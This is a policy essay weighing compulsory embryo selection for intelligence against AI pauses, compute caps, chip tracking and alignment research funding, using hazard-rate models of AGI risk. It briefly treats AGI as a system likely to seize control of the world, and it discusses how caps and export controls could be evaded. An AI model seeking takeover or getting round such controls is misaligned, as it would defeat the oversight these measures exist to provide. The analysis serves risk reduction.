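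The AI researcher Beren Millidge reviewed the necessary technology in late 2025, in an essay on what he calls the "biosingularity". He thought that reading embryos' DNA cheaply and reliably was the closest to being ready. The rest had further to go:

| Technology | What it would make possible | What it still lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Lab-grown eggs and sperm | Thousands of embryos, and repeated rounds of selection | Success in humans (researchers had managed it in mice) |
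| Editing many genes at once | Large changes with less selection | Reliable edits at many places in one genome |
| Better genetic data | Scores that hold up under heavy selection | Larger samples and better measurements of ability |
| Artificial wombs | Births on an industrial scale | Any animal carried from fertilisation to birth |

Artificial wombs matter mainly because Millidge imagines about ten million enhanced births a year, at a cost of a trillion dollars. Benson-Tilsen expects parents to use ordinary IVF, so his approach could work without artificial wombs.

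Editing has advanced since then. In *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, Tangermann (2026) reported that scientists had edited human embryos while they were still single cells. Every later cell descends from that one, so the change can reach the whole body. But thousands of variants each influence intelligence very slightly, so an editor would have to change a great many of them to produce a genius.

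The shortage of data may be the hardest problem. Some enthusiasts extrapolate to IQs of 300 by assuming that the effects of helpful variants add up. Geneticists can check that assumption among ordinary people, but very few people have extreme genetic scores and nobody has an IQ of 300. The scores are therefore least reliable for the genomes that supporters most want to create. Millidge accepts this but points out that a large population as able as the ablest people who have ever lived would still transform science. We know that such people are biologically possible because a few have existed.

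### How long it would take

A child born today could begin contributing to research in about twenty years, and present methods would add at most a few IQ points. Stronger methods would take longer to help because they still need years of development.

Benson-Tilsen guesses that $200 million to $1 billion could produce them within five or ten years, if regulators allowed it. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* guessed fifty years, admittedly wildly, reasoning that doctors would want to see a lightly modified generation reach adulthood before attempting anything stronger. Millidge expects 15 to 30 years of development and then at least 20 more for the children to grow up, since most historical geniuses made their first major contributions in their twenties. He also allows some time for research, for a total of 40 to 50 years.

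Benson-Tilsen is more optimistic about the biology, but his model of the later stages gives a similar total. In *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022), he assumes that enhanced people have no chance of solving alignment for the first 20 years after the method exists. They must then complete ten consecutive stages of research, which take an average of two years each. The solution arrives about 40 years after the method, or 45 to 50 years from now if the method takes five to ten years to develop.

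He concedes that this could be far too late, and that reprogenetics is almost useless if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives within 15 years. By AGI he means a system so capable that it would probably take over the world soon after its creation.

### What ten years are worth

Benson-Tilsen replies that nobody knows AGI will arrive so soon, and that bringing a lasting solution forward helps in every future where it arrives late. Suppose that AGI has the same hazard rate, h, every year and that its arrival means catastrophe. The chance of reaching year 40 safely is (1−h)^40. If humanity finds a lasting solution in year 40 instead of year 50, the gain is the chance that AGI would have arrived in between:

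(1−h)^40 − (1−h)^50

| Hazard rate | Median arrival of AGI | Chance of reaching year 40 | Chance of reaching year 50 | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 13.5 years | 12.9% | 7.7% | 5.2 |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.96 |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.01 |

Even if the hazard of AGI arriving is 10 per cent a year, solving the problem ten years sooner would reduce the risk by almost one percentage point. At 20 per cent, it would make almost no difference, because AGI would nearly always arrive long before anyone had solved the problem. The reduction is also small when the hazard is very low, because there is little risk to remove. It peaks at about 8 percentage points, when the hazard is a little over 2 per cent a year.

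The more detailed model in *The benefit of intervening sooner* gives similar results. With a hazard of 5 per cent, creating the method in five years instead of ten reduces the risk by 2.3 points, and creating it in five years instead of fifteen reduces it by 4.2. Raising the hazard to 10 per cent shrinks the 2.3-point reduction to about 0.4.

Benson-Tilsen acknowledges three simplifying assumptions: AGI is certain to cause a catastrophe if nobody has found a solution, enhanced people very probably find one, and the enhancement programme doesn't affect how soon AGI arrives. If AGI would instead be catastrophic only half the time, and enhanced researchers would succeed only half the time, the gain at a 5 per cent hazard falls from 5.2 points to about 1.3.

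It is much less clear what policy would bring the solution forward by ten years. Funding stem cell and genetics research might, but that limits nobody's rights. Forcing parents to use a method would not make scientists invent it sooner. It would increase the number of enhanced children once the method existed, so a government defending compulsion could count only the benefit of those additional children. Benson-Tilsen's figures measure the value of faster research, not of limiting anyone's choices, so they are a generous benchmark for the alternatives to match.

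### How soon AGI might arrive

Because the gain falls steeply as the hazard rises, the case for enhancement depends heavily on AI timelines. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), Benson-Tilsen argued that AGI was not very likely to come very soon, and that some people should work on plans in case it takes 20 or 50 years. He still thinks it unreasonable to be more than about 80 per cent confident that it will arrive within 15 years.

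He thinks AI systems mostly reproduce skills found in huge amounts of human writing, need far more examples than people do to learn something, and are poor at producing good new concepts. He also expects AI to speed up the most important research only slightly, since a shortage of programming is not what holds that research back.

Events in 2026 have weakened this case. In November, the independent AI evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using the company's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

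In the same month, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis since 1859. It is hard to see how an AI could contribute to such a proof by only reproducing old ideas.

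Some evidence still favours Benson-Tilsen. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI reports asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. One model achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement and the other 2 per cent. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and a computer can check a mathematical proof line by line. Alignment is neither well specified nor easy to check, so AI might get very good at building AI before it gets good at making AI safe. That would be bad for the world, and a plan that needs forty years might come too late.

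A hazard of 10 per cent a year implies a 79 per cent chance of AGI within 15 years, which is about the highest confidence Benson-Tilsen thinks anyone should have. Someone who thinks the 2026 evidence justifies 90 per cent confidence would have to assume a hazard of about 14 per cent a year, and the gain from ten years' acceleration would fall below 0.2 points.

The gain should be calculated at each plausible hazard rate and then averaged, weighted by probability, rather than calculated from a single rate. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 2 per cent or 20 per cent. Using the average rate of 11 per cent gives a gain of about 0.7 points. Averaging the gains at the two rates gives about 4 points, nearly all of it from the possibility that AGI is far away. Benson-Tilsen's argument therefore holds even if short timelines are fairly likely, as long as there is a real chance of long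 ones. A commenter on *New cause area* found the argument only "partially compelling" because it depends on that chance. It does, as does almost any plan for the second half of the century.

### Whether abler people would make AI more dangerous

All these calculations assume that enhancement does not change when AGI arrives. Benson-Tilsen lists reasons to doubt this in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, where he looks for the best case against his own project. He says he does not believe many of these reasons as stated, though some trouble him.

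His main worry is that enhancement could help AI researchers get further ahead of the people trying to restrain them. Companies that train ever larger models on proven methods mostly need money and chips, but exploratory research into new kinds of AI needs ideas, so very able people would speed it up more. This research is also harder to regulate, because inspectors can find a data centre but can't easily find a few theorists with ordinary computers. Regulation needs persuasion and negotiation more than ideas, and most of the people doing that work would be too old to have been enhanced.

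Extra intelligence may also help alignment research less than it helps AI development. People trying to make AI more powerful can test ideas on existing systems, and many teams can work on different ideas at once. Benson-Tilsen thinks the most important alignment problems will appear only in systems that don't exist yet, and that newcomers have to understand many failed approaches before trying another. Alignment work also requires patience and humility, which IQ tests don't measure. He concludes that alignment benefits most from a few extraordinarily able people, while AI development also benefits from many slightly abler ones.

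This is a serious problem for embryo selection as it exists today, which would mainly produce a large number of slightly more capable people. Wide use would also increase the number of exceptionally capable people, but they would grow up in a world where AI companies pay extremely well and the dangers of AI are already common knowledge. Many capable people who have heard the warnings now work for those companies anyway.

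One commenter estimated that about 11 million people have IQs above 145, then reduced this to several million after another reader questioned the assumptions. The commenter observed that almost none of these people are trying to reduce the risk from AI. If intelligence made people strategically wise, more of them should have noticed the risk. Benson-Tilsen called this probably his most important uncertainty. He tentatively answered that enhancement is still valuable, but that good parenting and a healthy intellectual culture would also matter.

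He had offered several replies in the companion post he wrote as tsvibt. One is the "reversal test". Hardly anyone thinks that making people *less* intelligent would reduce the risk, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the safest. More intelligence should therefore help. But a less intelligent population would probably take longer to build AGI, so the first step is not as obvious as it sounds. The present level might also be safer than either alternative for a reason other than coincidence, since laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are. (Benson-Tilsen makes this last point against himself.)

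He also suggests that AI developers can now dismiss critics for not understanding the technology. This would be harder if many obviously more capable and better-informed people said that AGI must not be built. That might well change the industry's attitude, but only if those people agreed with one another, and today's leading AI researchers disagree.

His complaint that some critics are insincere is weaker. He argues that anyone who really thinks society uses intelligence for bad ends should be working to fix society. Perhaps they should, but their failure to do so doesn't affect whether they are right.

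### Whether abler people would have good aims

Millidge objects instead that even if enhanced people could solve alignment, someone would first have to make sure they had good aims, which he thinks would be harder than aligning AI. Humans want power and status, and some are skilled at betrayal. Developers can read much of an AI's reasoning, restore an earlier version of it, copy it and run thousands of experiments on it, none of which they can do to a person. If parents selected for kindness as well as intelligence, they would have to wait about twenty years to find out whether it had worked. He asks what a government would do if a tenth of a generation turned out to be brilliant sociopaths.

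Yudkowsky and Soares are somewhat reassured that enhanced humans would have human brains and roughly human motives. Millidge is not, because he thinks that people learn the moral values that matter most here mainly from language and culture, and that language models learn them from the same sources. He also points out that human societies' values have changed so much over the centuries that earlier generations would be appalled by ours.

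He is right that high intelligence does not make people good. But his comparison assumes so many enhanced people that everyone else comes to depend on them. A few thousand gifted researchers could not copy themselves, and they would live among billions of other people, subject to the same laws and observed by their colleagues.

Millidge counts the variety among people as a disadvantage, because each new person might have bad aims, whereas developers need to align an AI only once. But variety also offers protection, because other enhanced researchers can notice and object if one of them is dangerous, while a flaw in an AI model is present in every copy. This protection would weaken if enhanced people formed a close community with the same blind spots, which Benson-Tilsen also lists as a danger.

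These objections can be quantified in the same way as the benefits. Suppose the hazard is 5 per cent a year and ordinary researchers would find a lasting solution in year 50. Enhanced people start work in year 20 and find it in year 40. If they have no other effect, humanity's chance of reaching a solution before a catastrophe rises from 7.7 to 12.9 per cent. If some of them join AI companies and raise the hazard to 6 per cent from year 20 onwards, the chance rises only to 10.4 per cent. If they raise the hazard to about 7.4 per cent, the chance is no better than it would have been without them.

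Nobody can say with confidence whether enhanced people would reduce AI risk or raise it. A government that compelled parents to use embryo selection would have to argue that enhanced people would reduce it, because a policy that raised the risk would fail at the suitability step, before a court compares it with any alternative.

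## Pauses and compute limits as alternatives

Slowing AI development would lower the hazard rate directly, so it could reduce the risk well before an enhanced child reached school age. But it could fail quickly if one country refused to take part, or if researchers found ways to train dangerous systems on fewer chips.

### How a pause would work

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Benson-Tilsen used to work, have drafted a treaty for a pause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would stop progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until development can continue safely, which the researchers think could take decades. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a moratorium,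 borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

The United States and China would agree first, because most leading developers are there. They would offer other states security and access to AI infrastructure in return for joining, and could impose sanctions on those that refused. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, a developer in a third country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

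The members would then limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model. Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic calculations a chip performs.

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |

The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times as much computation as the agreement would allow. People could keep using models that already existed.

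To enforce the limit, the members would have to know where the chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips using sales records, electricity consumption, inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new chips from the factory. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first need physical access to the chips to check that their owners were running old models and not training new ones.

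An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. Sixteen of them running at half that speed would take about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one. The 16-chip rule would therefore make a secret run above the banned level very slow, but do little to prevent a secret run that only required approval.

The agreement would also ban research aimed at superintelligence, including work on better training algorithms, because developers could otherwise keep improving their models without using more chips. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could monitor them through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work. The agreement would still allow narrower uses of AI, such as self-driving cars.

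If a country openly defied the agreement, the members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other ways of disrupting its work, presumably including sabotage or force. They might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had been solving problems for years and experts agreed that the researchers' methods worked.

### Why governments can control chips

Governments can regulate chips more easily than ideas. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which only a few companies can make and which together use a great deal of electricity.

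The mildest control is a reporting threshold. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, but it may still train the model. A training cap, like the one in the draft treaty, forbids training runs above a set limit.

Export controls restrict who can buy the chips, and location checks could show where they went afterwards. A trusted server could send a coded message to a chip, which would sign it with a secret key and send it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Scher and colleagues doubt that remote checks are enough on their own, because an owner could decline to install the software, so they want inspectors to find the chips first.

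People already evade export controls. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believes people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, PBS News reported. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that he denied having known of any diversion to China through Megaspeed, a company Nvidia supplied. Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed him on whether Nvidia had really counted every chip it shipped there.

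This is a problem for a treaty, but a smaller one than it seems, because China's government now has little reason to stop its companies from importing American chips. Under a joint pause, it would have promised to help find those chips and would want the United States to keep the same promise. China might still hide some. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the absolute number of hidden chips, so even a tiny share of world production could supply a secret project.

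### How much risk a pause could remove

Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. They do not turn this into a probability. The simple model in which enhancement brings a lasting solution forward from year 50 to year 40 can give a rough one. Suppose that a pause removes the hazard completely for some years, that alignment research continues at its usual pace, and that ordinary researchers find a lasting solution in year 50:

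| Length of the pause | Gain at a hazard of 5% a year, in percentage points | Gain at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 2 years | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 10 years | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| 20 years | 13.8 | 3.7 |

A ten-year pause gains exactly as much as solving the problem ten years sooner, because either one cuts humanity's exposure to the danger by ten years. A six-month American pause would fall far short. Compulsory embryo selection would also fall short, because compulsion would not speed up the science.

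Even an imperfect pause could help a great deal if it lasted. If it cut the annual hazard from 5 per cent to 1 per cent for all fifty years, the chance of reaching a solution safely would rise from about 8 per cent to about 60 per cent. Enhancement can't easily match this, because it does not reduce the hazard while the children grow up.

But a pause could make the years after it more dangerous. If companies stockpiled chips and ideas and then used them all at once, AI might advance faster than it would have without the pause. In this model, a ten-year pause has no net benefit if it raises the hazard from 5 to 6.2 per cent for the remaining forty years.

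Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would hurt industry and financial markets, give up America's lead in AI and forgo some of AI's benefits, but they argue for it without quantifying these losses. The forgone benefits might well be the largest loss, especially if better AI would have led to new medicines. They count mostly at the balancing step, because the necessity test is mainly about rights.

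### How better methods weaken a cap

A cap on computation prevents developers from building a model of a given ability only while training that model takes more computation than the cap allows. Suppose the computation needed falls to a third of its previous level every year. After five years, the same cap would permit 3^5 = 243 times as much effective training as it did at the start.

Scher and colleagues also use this rate, which means their limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three to give the same protection. Ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. This is their main reason for proposing to ban research as well as large training runs, since they consider monitoring home computers morally undesirable and doubt that anyone could do it.

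Other researchers have measured quite different rates. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. These improvements were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient, or 1.9 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared the abilities of leading models with their training compute, and put progress among the most efficient models at about 9 times a year, with estimates from 3 to 40.

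| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective training under a fixed cap after five years | Time until the cap allows 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times (Patel and Han, small models) | 24 times | 11 years |
| 3 times (Scher and colleagues) | 243 times | 6.3 years |
| 9 times (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, central estimate) | 59,000 times | 3.1 years |
| 40 times (the same work's highest estimate) | 100 million times | 1.9 years |

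Under a compute cap, algorithmic progress may be closer to the lower rates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. At 10^16 FLOP, ten years of progress might amount to a factor of only 20, compared with an earlier general estimate of 22,000. Developers who could not scale up would therefore miss some of the benefit of new methods, although 10^24 FLOP is a large run by the standards of that research.

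The same work found that progress comes in jumps, so a smooth yearly rate could hide the risk that a single invention defeats a cap that had worked well for years. At the scale typical of 2023, replacing an older design called the LSTM with the transformer accounted for 72 per cent of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale). Researchers disagree about how large its effect was. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of 7.2 times, while *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts it at 352 times for an early version of the transformer.

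The finding about data suggests that a research ban would be hard to enforce. Inspectors might recognise a new training algorithm, but a better way of choosing web pages to train on looks much like ordinary office work. However, Patel and Han think that careful selection may matter less for very large models.

### Signs of faster progress in 2026

The newest evidence suggests that progress has sped up, though it gives no rate for efficiency. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from these figures that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

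OpenAI could have achieved this by using more chips, better methods or both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a staff member at METR, which published the calculation, who thought that efficiency was a very large part of the wider acceleration in AI research. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up this kind of training for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and spare computing power at once. If gw is right, the sudden drop is partly a one-off, but this would only slightly reassure a regulator, because OpenAI will keep whatever better methods it found.

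Pachocki wants developers to use loss as a shared safety measure. Each company would promise not to train models below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor them well enough. This limit would not weaken as training became more efficient, because it applies to the loss a model reaches, not the number of chips used.

But loss covers only the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the proposal on behalf of Anthropic but notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, through which models later learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general scale of ability. Companies held to a limit on loss could put more effort into reinforcement learning,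 or use the time to find better ways to train models.

Scher and colleagues wanted governments to act before anyone trained a system that could automate much of AI development. After that, officials would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, which would be more intrusive. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI was already speeding up AI research by late 2026, so a pause adopted now would probably have to be more intrusive than the one Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025.

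### What governments had done by December 2026

Members of Congress have proposed several laws that would slow AI development or allow a regulator to do so. None has passed.

| Proposal | Main rule | Effect on the pace of AI |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan | The government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Indirect |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model | Delays releases |
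| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House | Models must meet federal standards, and government evaluators work inside the companies | A regulator could limit how fast abilities grow |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Nobody may develop superintelligence | A permanent ban, with a temporary pause on other advanced AI |

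According to Hashim and colleagues, the first three would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. The original FRONTIER Act, which two Republicans announced in July, instead aimed for uniform national rules on matters such as audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

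Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would let the regulator limit the inputs to AI development, which could include computing power, and require meaningful human oversight of research, in effect allowing it to ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work almost immediately, but most of the Act would not take effect for 18 months. In that time, efficiency would grow about fivefold if it tripled every year, and 27-fold at the faster rate of ninefold a year.

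*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) comes closest to the pause in the draft treaty. It defines superintelligence to include any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". On a literal reading, that might already cover some existing models. The bill would punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, and would commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that some employees of leading AI companies support the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

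President Trump has preferred voluntary promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that he and six AI companies signed an accord in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord hardly limits anyone's rights, but nothing in those terms would slow AI down.

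Companies that agreed to slow down might also face legal risk. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Public statements seem weak evidence of an agreement, but a joint limit on new models would be closer to what antitrust law forbids. Kaplan describes OpenAI's proposal as one that companies could adopt individually, which may reduce the risk. A law imposing the limit would avoid most of it, because companies that obey a law are not colluding.

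China and the United States have begun to talk about AI, but the reports cited here mention no limit on training. Fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda before their leaders met in Washington in September, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, though *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs. They also planned what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). At a second summit, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans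 in charge of military AI*).

### Whether an unadopted measure counts as available

This record would give a government defending compulsory embryo selection only a weak argument that a pause is not a real alternative, where the pause depends on measures within its own territory. In *Williams*, South Africa could not justify whipping by citing a shortage of resources that the state itself should have supplied. The United States could pass the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act without any other country's consent, so it could not call them unavailable just because Congress had chosen not to pass them. Nor could it argue that antitrust law kept companies from slowing down together if it had the power to grant an exemption and refused.

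The government would also be applying a double standard, because it has not adopted compulsory embryo selection either. Parents would surely resist that at least as strongly as AI companies resist licensing. A fair comparison should assume the same willingness to act on both policies and allow them the same amount of time. Stronger enhancement would take years to develop, and the children would need about twenty more to grow up, so a treaty that took ten years to negotiate could still take effect first.

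A worldwide pause is harder to judge because no single state can impose it. A court would have to ask whether the government had seriously tried to negotiate one, for example by offering China a pause with mutual inspections. The 2026 talks make it difficult to claim that such a pause is impossible, but they are a long way from a treaty.

A court might prefer to treat the uncertainty as part of the pause's effectiveness. At a hazard of 5 per cent, a perfect twenty-year pause gains 13.8 points and a solution ten years sooner gains 5.2. If a failed negotiation gained nothing, attempting a pause would have the higher expected gain if its chance of success were above about 37 per cent. Many diplomats would think that chance optimistic, but a much lower one might be enough, because compulsion alone could be expected to add far less than 5.2 points.

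Enhancement has one real advantage over a pause or compute limits, which is that a single country can pursue it alone. Denmark cannot make the United States and China pause AI development, but if a Danish researcher solved alignment, everyone could use the solution. A small country could therefore argue more plausibly than a superpower that a pause is beyond its reach. It would still have to explain why it couldn't fund alignment research by people already alive instead.

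### Whose rights the controls limit

Controls on AI limit several rights, and the strongest controls limit them severely. The severity ratings below are rough judgements on Alexy's scale of minor, moderate and serious interferences:

| Control | People affected | Main rights | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting large training runs | Large AI developers | Enterprise, confidentiality | Minor |
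| Export controls and location checks | Chip makers and their customers | Enterprise, property | Minor to moderate |
| Cap on training | AI developers and some academics | Enterprise, research | Moderate |
| Keeping chips in monitored facilities | Anyone with more than 16 H100s | Property, privacy | Moderate |
| Ban on some AI research | Thousands or tens of thousands of researchers | Research, speech, privacy | Serious |
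| Monitoring home computers | Almost everyone | Privacy, speech | Serious |

Governments routinely restrict what businesses may make and sell, and American courts usually accept such rules if they have a rational basis. Owners would keep their monitored chips and could use them for permitted work. Most of the controls in the upper half of the table resemble ordinary regulation of dangerous industries, though the inspections would be unusually thorough.

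A ban on research that stopped someone from publishing a training method would limit speech more clearly than a law that stopped a company from using the method on a thousand chips. Germany's constitution expressly protects the freedom of research, and an American appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Scher and colleagues reply that the United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research. Those restrictions are a precedent, but a weapon design is easier to define than an idea that might someday help to produce superintelligence.

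Compulsory embryo selection would affect far more people than a research ban. About 3.6 million children are born in the United States each year, and their parents would all have to conceive through IVF. A research ban would affect at most tens of thousands of people worldwide. The burdens also differ in kind. A researcher who had to give up one line of work could take up another, including many other uses of AI, but a woman who had to undergo hormone injections and egg retrieval would have no other lawful way to have a genetically related child. On the qualitative reading of "least restrictive", which gives more weight to more valuable freedoms, she loses more than a company that can't train a larger model.

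Premise 4 is therefore plausible when the alternative to a pause is compulsory selection, but much less so when the alternative is a milder enhancement policy. Withholding a small tax allowance from parents who refuse selection would restrict freedom less than a law that threatened researchers with 20 years in prison. The necessity test might not even apply to a simple subsidy.

Critics of a pause also worry that the power to track chips and researchers would help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues accept the danger but think the present course is worse, because superintelligence could give enormous power to between one and ten people. That is a good reason to prefer a pause to doing nothing, but it does not show that a pause is milder than enhancement, as premise 4 requires. Rakić and Ćirković's fear of global surveillance is more relevant, since they see voluntary enhancement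 as the way to avoid it.

How intrusive a pause became would depend largely on whether the research ban worked. If the ban held back new training methods, inspectors could concentrate on data centres and a fairly small group of specialists. If it failed, and a few ordinary computers were enough to train a dangerous system, governments would have to let the cap lapse or monitor people's homes. That surveillance would intrude on almost everybody, so a pause that relied on it would no longer clearly limit rights less than compulsory embryo selection.

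## Research funding, recruitment and non-reproductive ways to raise ability

A pause gives researchers more time, but the research still has to be done. Governments could pay for more alignment research, recruit more people to do it, give some of the work to AI systems, or make people more capable without choosing their genes. Most of these measures easily satisfy premise 4, because grants and job offers don't force anyone to do anything. Taxpayers would have to fund them, but courts rarely treat an ordinary tax as a serious limit on a right. Premise 3 is harder to defend because it requires the measures to reduce the risk as much as enhancement would.

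### What donors spend

Private donors pay for much of the safety research done outside AI companies. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives figures for thirteen funders:

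| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |
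| Total | $566 million | $1,852 million |

The totals are rough. They count some money twice, because some funders give to other funders, and they include policy work. But they leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety staff. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November, so its figure is an estimate. Governments have spent much less than the donors. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has announced the first 60 grants from its Alignment Project, which has £27 million from several governments, companies and charities.

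Alignment research is not cheap compared with enhancement. Donors expect to spend more on AI safety in 2026 alone than the $200 million to $1 billion that Benson-Tilsen thinks would produce strong enhancement methods. A judge who followed Barak would count the extra cost against research funding, though one who followed *Williams* might expect the state to pay it.

### Whether money or people are scarcer

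In 2025, about 600 people worked full-time on technical research at organisations known for AI safety, and about 500 worked on policy, advocacy and similar tasks. In 2022, the figures were about 300 and 100. These counts miss many academics who do relevant work but don't call it AI safety. Olson (2026) guessed in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

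Donations more than tripled between 2025 and 2026, and the number of experienced researchers can't have grown nearly as fast. Coefficient Giving has too few staff to make grants as quickly as it would like, and it finds more promising projects than people to work on them. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years but depend on very few advisers to find projects. It is a recruitment notice for Coefficient Giving, which has a reason to stress the shortage. But the funder's spending supports the claim, since an organisation short of money would not approve grants this fast.

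Junior researchers are not scarce either. Fellowships expected to train between 2,000 and 2,500 of them in 2026, more than three times the number of technical researchers counted a year earlier. MATS, one of the largest fellowship programmes, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that the field is short of senior people who can supervise beginners. Each can mentor only a few people well, so organisations hire those who need little supervision and turn away many who might have become good with help. The interviewees found "research taste", the ability to choose promising questions and drop bad ones, especially hard to teach.

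If a government added another billion dollars to research funding, it would probably get much less for its money than the first donors did. It could do more by paying for things that produce senior researchers, such as university posts and doctoral places. A new doctoral student might be ready to supervise others in about ten years, half the time a newborn needs to start contributing at all. The number of technical safety researchers has recently grown by about 21 per cent a year. If that rate continued for the twenty years an enhanced child takes to grow up, 600 researchers would become about 27,000.

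### The price of one more researcher

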